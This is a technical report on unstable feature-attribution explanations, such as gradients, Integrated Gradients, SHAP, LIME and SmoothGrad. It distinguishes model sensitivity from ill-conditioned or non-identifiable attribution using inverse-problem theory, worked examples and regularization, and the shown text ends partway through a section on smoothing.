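# Unstable Explanations of Machine Learning Models: Model Sensitivity or Ill-Conditioned Attribution

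## Unstable explanations and their possible causes

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine learning model. Given a model and an input, they score each feature of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each field of a loan application, by how much it mattered to the prediction. Lenders and hospitals use these scores to justify or check decisions, and developers use them to find faults in their models. However, the scores are often unstable, meaning that two nearly identical inputs with the same prediction can receive very different scores.

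In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) computed a saliency map (a picture of the pixel scores) for a photograph, using a standard image classifier (a ResNet, a type of deep neural network). They then used an optimiser to search slightly altered versions of the photograph for the one whose map differed most from the original map, relative to the size of the change in the image. A person can hardly tell the two images apart. The classifier labelled both "bull mastiff", with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their saliency maps look very different.

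This pair came from a deliberate search for a worst case, so it does not show how often the problem occurs with ordinary photographs. The same paper also reports milder cases. Adding random noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the classifier's probabilities but still changed the scores considerably, and for some methods dramatically.

The two maps do not show why they differ. The classifier may depend on different pixels in the two images, even though its output is the same. Or it may treat both images alike, and the attribution method may have amplified a trivial difference between the images.

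### Models, attributions and six methods

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns one number, such as a probability of repayment or a classifier's score for one class. An attribution is a vector of $d$ scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define an attribution method as any rule that turns $f$ and $x$ into such a vector, where the scores measure the contribution of the feature values to $f(x)$. This definition leaves "contribution" open, and its meaning varies between methods. It therefore helps to name the target quantity that the attribution should recover, such as the model's exact slope at $x$ or its average trend in the neighbourhood.

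The plain gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, is the simplest method. Its $i$-th entry is the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes and the others stay fixed. For images, people usually plot the absolute values, which gives a saliency map like those of the bull mastiff.

Where a model's output has levelled off, the plain gradient is close to zero even for the features that brought it there. Integrated Gradients gets around this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, or an average applicant) to $x$:

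$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness.

Grad-CAM explains convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images. The last convolutional layer produces coarse maps $M_k$, each marking where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \omega_k M_k\big)$, where $\omega_k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to map $k$, averaged over all positions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The resulting heatmap shows regions instead of single pixels.

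LIME needs only the ability to query the model, not access to its gradients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the method as perturbing the input, recording the model's responses and fitting a sparse linear model to them. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution scores.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in the set $S$ keep their actual values and the others take values from a set of background cases. Feature $i$ then gets its average marginal contribution over all sets that leave it out:

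$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

with $N$ the set of all features. The sum runs over so many sets that, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note, exact computation is generally out of reach beyond about 20 features. Special algorithms exist for decision trees. For other models, most software samples.

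Finally, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k)$, where each $\varepsilon_k$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothing scale.

### What varies: the model, the input or the settings

The plain gradient, and Grad-CAM as described here, depend only on the model and the input. The other four methods also depend on settings: a baseline for Integrated Gradients, a set of background cases for SHAP, a noise level for SmoothGrad, and a number of samples and a random seed for any method that samples, such as LIME. If $s$ denotes all such settings, an explanation is in general a function $A(f, x, s)$ of the model, the input and the settings, and it can be unstable in any of these that it depends on. Calling an explanation unstable is therefore incomplete without saying which of the three changed.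 *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey by Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), sorts published definitions of robustness in much the same way, by whether they perturb the input, the model or the method's settings.

The bull mastiff example varies $x$. Sarpong and Commey give an example that varies $s$ and is small enough to check by hand. Their function is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, evaluated at the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of $1/2$. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives scores of $(0, 1)$, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both results are correct, but the first compares the input with having neither feature, while the second compares it with having $x_1$ already. A reader who sees the scores without the baseline can't tell which comparison they reflect.

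*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) examines how explanations change when the model $f$ changes. Elangovan and Ting trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays, saved each one before and after fine-tuning, and compared the heatmaps from the two stages on the same 2,430 X-rays, all of which every network had classified correctly both times. They measured overlap, the area highlighted by both heatmaps divided by the area highlighted by either. Under LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 looked the most stable, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. Under Grad-CAM++, another relative, DenseNet201 had the higher overlap, 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. So it makes little sense to call a network's explanations stable without naming the method. The reversal does not show which method tracked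 the real changes inside InceptionV3, because that would require independent evidence of what changed in the network.

### Four causes

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) collects the causes that researchers have proposed for unstable attributions. Some researchers blame the attribution method, while others blame abrupt local behaviour of the model, random sampling inside the method, or the existence of several equally good answers. A loan application can illustrate each of these four separate mechanisms.

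One possible cause is model sensitivity, a real change in the model's own behaviour between nearby inputs. For example, a lender's model might compute one sub-score for income, $u$, and one for savings, $v$, both between 0 and 1, and use the lower one as the applicant's score: $f = \min(u, v)$. An applicant with $u = 0.499$ and $v = 0.500$ gets a score of 0.499, and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, which attributes the score entirely to income. If $u$ rises to 0.501, the score becomes 0.500 and the gradient becomes $(0, 1)$, which attributes the score entirely to savings. Both gradients are exactly right, although the score changed by only 0.001. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) describe the same effect in neural networks, whose decision boundaries consist of many nearly flat pieces. Near the point where two pieces meet, a small change in the input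 can turn the gradient from horizontal to vertical.

Ill-conditioning is magnification by the method. Suppose now that the score rises steadily with income, by 0.2 percentage points for every extra 1,000 a year, and does so for everybody, but that the lender's system displays only whole percentages. Someone estimates the effect of income by adding 100 to it, reading off the new score and dividing the difference by the step. The true change is 0.02 points. For about 49 applicants in 50 the display does not move and the estimate is zero. For the one who happens to sit just under a rounding boundary the display jumps a full point, and the estimate is 10 points per 1,000, fifty times the truth. The model treats all these people identically. The division by a small step has turned a rounding error into a finding. (Mathematicians call problems with this defect ill-posed.)

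There is some evidence that real methods do this. In a companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that most attribution methods are not robust even when the model they explain is. How much of this instability is due to magnification depends on whether "robust" refers only to the model's output or also to its gradient. The $\min$ model, for example, has a perfectly robust output but a gradient that flips.

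The $\min$ model also shows that which of these two causes applies depends on the target quantity. If the target is the exact slope at the applicant's own position, the flip from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ is entirely model sensitivity. But real changes in income are not infinitesimal, and the first applicant gains only a thousandth from a higher income before savings become the limit. If the target is instead the average trend nearby, with a smoothing scale of 0.05, the correct values are about $(0.506, 0.494)$ for the first applicant and $(0.494, 0.506)$ for the second. This target barely changes between the two applicants, so a plain gradient that flips is an ill-conditioned way to estimate it.

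Non-identifiability means that several different attributions fit the available information equally well. For example, if a form asks for both yearly and monthly income, one figure is always twelve times the other. A model that uses only the yearly figure, a model that uses only the monthly one and a model that uses both can then give every real applicant the same prediction, so nobody can tell from the predictions which field mattered. Wang and colleagues explain that there are $d$ unknown attribution scores and only one prediction, so without further conditions there are infinitely many solutions. In the income example, someone who can query the model with impossible applications, in which the two incomes contradict each other, can find out which field it uses, though it is unclear whether the model's behaviour on such applications is worth knowing.

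Attributions can be unstable even when features are correlated rather than exact copies. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a simulation with 30 models and ten features in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. For 7 of the 20 pairs of features from the same group, the order of importance was unstable across models, and for the worst pair it flipped 48 percent of the time, close to chance. When one class had five times as many cases as the other, all 20 pairs were unstable. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares types of model and finds that models with identical predictions gave importance to different features in more than a third of cases. In one example, a tree-based model and a logistic regression both rated a defendant as high-risk, the former mainly on prior convictions (38 percent) and the latter mainly on age (42 percent).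 Both attributions may correctly describe what each model uses, but the shared prediction gives no basis for choosing between them as an explanation of why the defendant is high-risk.

Another cause is estimation noise, the variation between runs of a method that samples at random, with model and input fixed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of Alice, whose loan application a credit model rejects with high confidence. SHAP's top three reasons are the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the duration of the loan. A second run of the same software on the same model and application instead gives her savings, her checking account and her credit history. Only the random sampling inside the method differed between the runs. More computation reduces estimation noise but not the other three causes, since extra sampling cannot make $\min(u,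 v)$ less abrupt or tell yearly from monthly income. When SHAP values come from $M$ randomly drawn orderings of the features, the variance falls in proportion to $1/M$.

In practice, these causes occur together. A LIME explanation could be affected by all four at once if the applicant is near a kink in the model, the features are correlated, and LIME uses a few hundred random samples.

### Why the diagnosis matters

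Subhash and colleagues distinguish model sensitivity, which is how much the output $f(x)$ changes with the input, from explanation sensitivity, which is how much the explanation changes. A faithful explanation of a fast-changing model may have to change fast itself, but an explanation can also be more or less sensitive than its model. Their definition of model sensitivity covers only the output, which is too narrow for gradient methods. The bull mastiff's probability moved by 0.0001, but its gradient may still have changed direction sharply. Model sensitivity must include changes in the gradient too.

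SHAP scores and the model's average output add up to $f(x)$. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, point out that if each score $i$ stays within $\varepsilon_i$ of its value throughout some region, the prediction cannot change by more than $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_d$ there. Stable scores therefore require a stable model, but a stable model can still have unstable scores, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the sum. In their heart disease example, some of a patient's 50 nearest neighbours have positive SHAP scores for age and others have negative ones, even among people of nearly the same age, and a doctor who sees only that patient's score cannot tell that this is the case.

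Mistaking either cause of instability for the other does harm. If the attributions of the $\min$ model are smoothed, both applicants receive roughly "half income, half savings", which is decent advice for them. But an auditor who sees only the smoothed scores won't learn that the lender's rule has a sharp corner, which is a real feature of the model. In the rounding example, the opposite mistake leads the unlucky applicant to believe that income counts fifty times as much as it does, and they may take a second job because of it.

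The same confusion can distort research on attribution methods. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that common robustness tests count the network's weaknesses as faults of the attribution method. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies of an image when uniform noise was at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85 percent when the noise was 0.06. When the predicted class changes, a change in the attribution is hardly the method's fault. They propose comparing attributions only between nearby inputs that also produce similar outputs. This excludes the crudest cases, but not the bull mastiff or the $\min$ model, where the gradient can change direction even though the output barely changes.

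*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) stresses that a reader cannot tell a meaningful difference from an artefact by inspecting the explanation. It also reports that LIME's own measure of fit stayed essentially constant across conditions in which its scores changed.

Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a method. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the least sensitive explanation possible is a constant. For example, a program that outputs "income 0.5, savings 0.5" for every applicant and every model is perfectly stable in $f$, $x$ and $s$, but worthless. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) gives the same warning and reports that Greedy-AS, the method it proposes, had relatively high sensitivity. The researchers suspect that this was because Greedy-AS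 follows the model's decision boundary closely.

A stability score needs to be paired with a measure of faithfulness, which is how accurately the attribution describes the model. The two can conflict, but Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing improved both in most of their experiments. A method can also become more stable by computing a different quantity from the intended one, which is harder to notice than an attribution that never changes. When Hwang and colleagues replaced SHAP's random background cases with cluster averages, the results varied less from run to run, but they could differ sharply from the scores computed with the full training data.

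## Attribution as an inverse problem

A CT scanner sends X-rays through a body from many directions and records how much of each ray comes out on the other side. Predicting the readings for a given body is a forward problem, and working out what is inside the body from the readings is the inverse problem. A forward operator $K$ turns the unknown $z$ into data $y = Kz$, and the task is to find $z$ from $y$. Real readings contain errors, so the data are $y = Kz + e$, and much of the theory is about how a small error $e$ changes the estimate of $z$.

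Attribution has a similar structure, with the model's outputs as the data and the target quantity as the unknown. If the target is the model's slope, for example, the forward operator is integration, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the change in output. Recovering the slopes from the outputs requires differentiation, a textbook example of an unstable inverse problem.

### Hadamard's conditions and the condition number

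In 1902 Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and it depends continuously on the data (stability). A problem that fails any of them is ill-posed. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (Schönlieb and Shumaylov, 2025) illustrates each failure with systems of linear equations. With more equations than unknowns, errors in the data can make the equations contradict one another, leaving no solution. With fewer equations than unknowns, there may be infinitely many solutions. With equal numbers, there can be exactly one solution, but a small change in the data may change it drastically.

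Attributions can fail in the same ways. The $\min(u, v)$ model has no gradient where $u = v$, the duplicate income fields leave the attribution undetermined, and the whole-percentage display magnifies rounding errors.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if perfect data would determine it. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, point out that identifiability covers only Hadamard's uniqueness condition. An identifiable quantity may still be impossible to estimate, because arbitrarily small errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer.

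Continuity is a yes-or-no property, and for practical purposes it is too weak. Every linear map between finite-dimensional spaces is continuous, so a linear system with exactly one solution always passes Hadamard's test, even when its solution is useless. The condition number measures how bad things can get. Li (2026), in *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences*, gives the short derivation. Suppose $Kz = y$ and an error $\delta y$ in the data shifts the solution by $\delta z$. Then $\delta z = K^{-1}\delta y$, so $\|\delta z\| \le \|K^{-1}\|\,\|\delta y\|$. Also $\|y\| \le \|K\|\,\|z\|$. Combining the two gives

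$$\frac{\|\delta z\|}{\|z\|} \le \kappa(K)\,\frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|y\|}, \qquad \kappa(K) = \|K\|\,\|K^{-1}\| .$$

The condition number $\kappa$ is therefore an upper bound on the ratio of the relative error in the answer to the relative error in the data. The best possible value is 1. The equations $z_1 + z_2 = 2$ and $z_1 + 1.01 z_2 = 2.01$ form a poorly conditioned system, with a condition number of about 400. Their solution is $(1, 1)$, but if the last number changes from 2.01 to 2.02, the solution becomes $(0, 2)$. A change of about 0.35 percent in the data changes the answer by 100 percent, a magnification of about 280.

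A problem like this one is ill-conditioned, meaning that its solution exists, is unique and is technically stable, but small errors in the data ruin it. In practice, reducing noise in the data improves the solution to an ill-conditioned problem but cannot make a non-identifiable problem have a single solution. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026) includes CT scans among its examples. A low-dose scan from all angles is ill-conditioned, so less noise in the readings improves the picture. A scan from a limited range of angles is non-identifiable, because several different pictures would fit even noiseless readings. The paper places scans from a few well-spread angles between the two, since their readings determine the picture only when combined with general knowledge of what bodies look like.

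### Why differentiation is unstable

*Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) uses a sine wave to show that differentiation is unstable. Suppose the data are the values of some function plus an error of $\delta\sin(2\pi k t)$. The error never exceeds $\delta$, but its derivative is $2\pi k\delta\cos(2\pi k t)$, which reaches $2\pi k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $k = 1000$, an error of at most 0.001 in the values becomes an error of up to 6.3 in the derivative. Increasing $k$ makes the error in the derivative arbitrarily large while $\delta$ stays the same, so differentiation fails Hadamard's stability condition.

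A computer stores the function's values at only $N$ grid points and differentiates by subtracting neighbouring values and dividing by the spacing. This is a finite linear problem and so technically stable, but Bednarski and Roith show that it can magnify errors by a factor of more than $N - 1$. A finer grid makes this worse, even though it ought to help. The lender's rounding example has a fixed step of 100, so strictly speaking it is ill-conditioned, and it becomes ill-posed only as the step shrinks to zero.

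Larger steps reduce the magnification but introduce a different error, because the slope itself changes over the length of the step. If the data are accurate to within $\delta$ and the curvature of the function is at most $M$, a difference quotient with step $h$ has an error of roughly

$$\frac{\delta}{h} + M h .$$

The best step and the remaining error are both proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, so data a hundred times more accurate give a slope only ten times more accurate. Choosing this step requires some prior knowledge of the function's smoothness. Ramm proves in *On a new notion of regularizer* that the method works for all admissible functions at once if enough is known about their smoothness, and that otherwise no method does, not even a nonlinear one. For example, suppose all the readings are zero and accurate to within $\delta$, and we know only that the function's slope stays between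 $-1$ and $1$. The function may be flat, or it may be a sawtooth of height $\delta$ whose slope is $1$ or $-1$ almost everywhere. No procedure can tell these apart from the readings, however small $\delta$ is.

### A line with a ripple

The following function puts the same difficulty inside a model:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + \cos(100x).$$

Its values never differ from the straight line $x$ by more than 0.01, and on an ordinary plot the two are hard to tell apart. Its gradient, however, swings between 0 and 2, and it gets from one extreme to the other whenever $x$ moves by $\pi/100$, or about 0.031. Two neighbouring inputs show the effect:

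| Input $x$ | Gradient | Effect of raising $x$ by 0.001 | Effect of raising $x$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.0020 | 0.995 |
| 0.0314 | 0 | 0.0000017 | 1.005 |

The plain gradient assigns the feature twice the importance implied by the overall trend at $x = 0$, and no importance at $x = 0.0314$.

No calculation error is involved here. The software that trains neural networks computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which breaks the program into elementary operations with known derivatives and combines those derivatives by the chain rule. This method doesn't divide by a small step, so the magnification described above doesn't arise. For programs built from differentiable functions, the result is exact apart from ordinary rounding error, as *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023) notes. With functions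 that have a kink, such as ReLU, it can be wrong at some inputs. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, which has slope 1 everywhere, but software that uses 0 as the slope of ReLU at its kink returns 0 at $x = 0$. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) proves that the procedure is still correct for such functions in a slightly weaker sense, which allows exceptions at isolated points like this one. Real inputs, such as photographs or loan applications, will rarely fall exactly on a kink.

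So is the swing from 2 to 0 model sensitivity or ill-conditioning? The answer that follows is the author's own analysis, although its ingredients are standard. Let $T(x)$ be the target quantity at $x$, let $A(x)$ be the attribution, and let $E(x) = A(x) - T(x)$ be the attribution's error. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$A(x') - A(x) = \big[T(x') - T(x)\big] + \big[E(x') - E(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the real change in the model's behaviour, and the second is the change the method adds. If the target is the exact gradient, automatic differentiation makes no error, so the second bracket is zero and the first accounts for the whole change of $-2$. The instability then comes from the model's curvature. If the target is the trend, $T$ equals 1 at both inputs, so the first bracket is zero and the whole change of $-2$ is error. The ripple then acts as noise in the data, and the gradient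 is an ill-conditioned estimate of the trend, because a disturbance of 0.01 in the values produces an error of up to 1 in the slope.

The two cases have the same model, method, inputs and numbers, and differ only in the target. The target therefore determines whether the instability counts as the model's or the method's. The same was true of the earlier $\min(u, v)$ example, where the gradient jumped at a single kink. The rippled line is smooth everywhere, so the problem can arise without kinks.

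Numerical analysts also use "condition number" for the rate at which a function's value changes with its argument. For the function that takes $x$ to $f'(x)$, this rate is $|f''(x)|$, which reaches 100 on the rippled line, so in that sense even the exact gradient is ill-conditioned. This report calls that model sensitivity and reserves "ill-conditioned" for cases where the target hardly changes, a convention that gives the two causes different names.

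Much of the literature on saliency maps implicitly takes the trend as its target. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the averaging method of that name, tracks the derivatives with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values as the whole photograph moves a very short way towards a second image. The derivatives fluctuate strongly. The paper suggests that the speckle in saliency maps may come from these "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives", and it proposes averaging them away. On the rippled line, averaging over a stretch much wider than one ripple brings the gradient back to almost exactly 1. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the same reason for smoothing, and describes the abrupt changes as often artefacts of the network's piecewise-linear structure.

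But the pixel experiment shows only that the network's gradient changes direction quickly. Even if this is an artefact of the network's structure, it is a real property of the network, and whether it is meaningless depends on what the explanation is for. Someone searching for tiny changes to an image that alter its classification needs the exact slope, including the ripples. In the table, raising $x$ by 0.001 has about 1,200 times more effect at one input than at the other. The last column applies to an applicant who wonders what effect a substantially higher income would have. There, the two inputs differ by 1 percent and the gradient is misleading at both.

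### Nearby inputs and nearby models

The rippled line, so far an example of instability in the input, also shows instability in the model. At $x = 0$ the straight line has gradient 1 and the rippled line has gradient 2, although their outputs never differ by more than 0.01. Continuity in $x$ means that one model's gradient changes gradually from input to input, and it holds for every model with bounded curvature. Continuity in $f$ means that two models with nearly equal outputs have nearly equal gradients at the same input. This can fail even between models whose gradients are constant. For example, a linear model that uses only yearly income and an equivalent one that uses only monthly income agree on every real applicant, but their gradients point to different fields.

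Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make the general version of the argument using the loss, the quantity that training minimises. They add $\varepsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss, which changes it by at most $\varepsilon$, but the absolute changes in its gradient can sum to $m \varepsilon D$ for an input with $D$ features. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this sum grows without limit as the frequency $m$ rises, and it can be especially large for images because they have so many features. They also note that when a network is very confident, its loss and loss gradient are both close to zero, so even gentle disturbances left over from training can swamp the gradient.

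Limiting curvature helps because, by a classical inequality, if two functions differ by at most $\delta$ on the whole line and the curvature of their difference is at most $M$, their slopes differ by at most $\sqrt{2\delta M}$. For the ripple, $\delta = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, so the limit is about 1.4, and the actual difference is 1. With a curvature limit of 1 instead of 100, the slopes could differ by only 0.14. This supports the recommendation in Srinivas's post *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* to train models to be as smooth as possible. A reader's comment below the post fairly notes that the trouble comes from models that agree nearly everywhere of interest, and that a gradient may describe what a model does in directions that no realistic input takes. A smoothness penalty also doesn't help choose between the yearly-income and monthly-income models, since both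 are as smooth as a model can be.

Integrated Gradients might seem to escape, because its scores must add up to a difference between two outputs, and outputs are stable. With a single feature it does escape. From the baseline 0, the rippled line gets a score of $f(x) - f(0)$, which is always within 0.01 of the straight line's score. With two features only the total has this protection. Take $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ at the point $(1, 1)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$, where each feature scores 0.5. Now add the ripple $0.01\sin\big(100(x_1 - x_2)\big)$. Along the straight path from the baseline, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, so the ripple itself is zero, but its partial derivatives there are $+1$ and $-1$. The scores become 1.5 and $-0.5$. They still add up to 1, and no output has changed by more than 0.01, but the second feature now seems to count against the prediction. (This example is also the author's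 own.)

Completeness can even hide a model's local behaviour. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) considers methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of models equal the sum of its scores for each model. For any such complete and linear method, two models can receive identical attributions even though one rises in a feature near the input and the other falls.

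### Logits and class probabilities

Bounded curvature cannot cure every case of non-identifiability, and one case affects ordinary image classifiers. Such a network computes one number per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, called the logits. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the class probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged at every input. The numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax gain the same factor $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. But the gradient of logit $i$ changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$. Since $g$ is arbitrary, the logit gradient for a given class can become the gradient of any function.

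For example, suppose a loan model uses an income sub-score $u$ and a savings sub-score $v$. Its logit is $2u$ for "repays" and 0 for "defaults", so the probability of repayment is $1/(1 + e^{-2u})$. The gradient of the "repays" logit with respect to $(u, v)$ is $(2, 0)$, which gives income all the credit. Adding $g = 5v - 2u$ to both logits changes them to $5v$ and $5v - 2u$ but leaves the probability of repayment the same. The gradient of the "repays" logit is now $(0, 5)$, which gives savings all the credit, although savings don't affect either probability.

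The added function here is linear, so it has no curvature, and both attributions are perfectly stable in $x$. Smoothing doesn't help, because the average of $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$ still contains the average of $\nabla g$. Choosing a target that the probabilities determine does help. The gradient of $\log p_i$ is $\nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$, and any $\nabla g$ cancels because the probabilities add up to 1. It also cancels in the gradient of the difference between two logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs may produce networks with the same outputs and the same probability gradients but very different logit gradients. Saliency maps computed from probabilities would then agree across the two networks, while those computed from logits would not.

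Whether this counts as non-identifiability again depends on the target. If the target is the behaviour of one particular logit, nothing is ambiguous, because anyone with access to the network can read off that logit, and its gradient is definite. The ambiguity arises when people treat the logit's gradient as an explanation of the classification. According to Srinivas and Fleuret, a large share of saliency research does this, including the original work on Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad.

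Logit gradients can be anything, yet in practice they often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that training happens to choose a meaningful $g$. One can read $e^{f_i(x)}$, up to a constant, as an estimate of how common the image $x$ is among images of class $i$, and logit gradients may look sensible to the extent that this hidden estimate resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One version was standard, one had a penalty that improved the hidden estimate, one had a penalty that worsened it, and one had a penalty on large gradients. They then used each version's gradients to pick the least important pixels for the standard network, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured how much accuracy the standard network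 kept. It kept more accuracy when the pixels were picked using gradients from the improved version or the gradient-penalised version than when they were picked using its own.

This fits their hypothesis, but it could also have another explanation. The two successful penalties made the networks smoother, and a smoother network's gradient may be a better estimate of the trend in the standard one. In either case, the standard network's exact gradient was not the best guide to which pixels it could do without. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret models or, failing that, recommend using them only with models trained under one of these two penalties. Both penalised models were less accurate than the standard network, which scored 78.0 percent. The more accurate of the two, trained with the gradient penalty, scored 76.6 percent.

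### Where the analogy stops

In a CT scan, the body exists independently of the software, and a surgeon can in principle check the picture against it. A model's trend, however, depends on the scale over which somebody chooses to average. For the rippled line, the choice is easy because the ripples are 0.06 wide and the line has no other fluctuations at larger scales, so every reasonable scale gives the same trend. A real network may fluctuate at many scales, in which case each smoothing scale gives a different trend, and whether "the target has hardly changed" depends on the scale the analyst picked.

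Another difference is that the ripple is part of the model, while noise in a scan comes from outside the body. The lender's system would give an applicant the score that includes the ripple, so treating the ripple as noise means deciding that small effects do not matter.

Stable solutions of inverse problems depend on prior knowledge, and physics has plenty of it. Li describes physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, as natural regularizers because they rule out most implausible solutions in advance, and argues that the social sciences have nothing comparable. Trained networks arguably lack such constraints too. *SmoothGrad* acknowledges that typical training gives no reason to expect derivatives to vary smoothly, so a smoothness assumption made to stabilise an attribution may be false of the model.

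A more basic objection is that many attribution methods have no stated target. In *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues criticize a loop in which "the method defines the problem it solves". Their example is LIME, whose inventors never specified which features it should highlight, so whatever the algorithm returns counts as importance. They conclude that researchers should define what a correct explanation is before working to make explanations more robust.

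This is too strong as a claim about all methods. Once their settings are fixed, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP each define one exact quantity, so it makes sense to ask how stable that quantity is and how stably a program computes it. Sarpong and Commey take a similar view. They argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually has no answer until one states the choices behind them, such as the baseline or the meaning of a missing feature, and they want studies to report those choices. Stating them makes an attribution well defined, but the attribution may still not answer the reader's question.

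Haufe and colleagues give an example of an attribution that is stable but wrong for one of two possible targets. The task is to predict a quantity $Y$ from two measurements, $X_1 = Y - X_2$ and $X_2$, where $X_2$ is unrelated to $Y$. The best model is $X_1 + X_2$, which recovers $Y$ perfectly because $X_2$ cancels. In medicine, $X_2$ could be age if a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. The model's gradient is $(1, 1)$ at every input. This attribution is right if the target is the effect of changing one measurement while the other stays fixed, but wrong if the target is which measurements carry information about $Y$, because $X_2$ alone carries none. Under either target, the attribution would get a perfect score on a test of stability in $x$. It would also do so on the usual test of faithfulness, since removing $X_2$ makes the model's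 predictions worse.

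## Smoothing gradients as a form of regularization

The usual remedy for an ill-conditioned problem is regularization, which replaces the problem with a nearby stable one and accepts a systematic error, or bias, in return. The best-known form is Tikhonov's penalty. Instead of solving $Kz = y$ exactly, one looks for the $z$ that minimises

$$\|Kz - y\|^2 + \alpha\|z\|^2 .$$

The first term measures how badly $z$ fits the data, and the second penalizes large solutions. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

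In the equations from the previous section, $z_1 + z_2 = 2$ and $z_1 + 1.01 z_2 = 2.01$, changing 2.01 to 2.02 moves the solution from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 2)$ when there is no penalty. With a penalty of $\alpha = 0.01$, the same change moves it only from $(0.995, 1.000)$ to $(0.995, 1.005)$. If the truth is $(1, 1)$, the bias is half a percent. But if 2.02 was an accurate reading and the truth is $(0, 2)$, the penalised answer is stable but badly wrong. The data barely distinguish the two solutions, so the penalty determines the answer and pulls it towards the smaller one.

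Bednarski and Roith explain the mechanism through singular values, the factors by which $K$ stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. Solving the equations means dividing by each singular value $s$. The smaller one here is about 0.005, so errors in that direction are magnified about 200 times. Tikhonov's penalty replaces $1/s$ with $s/(s^2 + \alpha)$, which never exceeds $1/(2\sqrt{\alpha})$, or 5 when $\alpha = 0.01$.

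Another form of regularization, mollification, averages a function over a narrow window around each point. With a Gaussian window of width $\sigma$, the mollified function is

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

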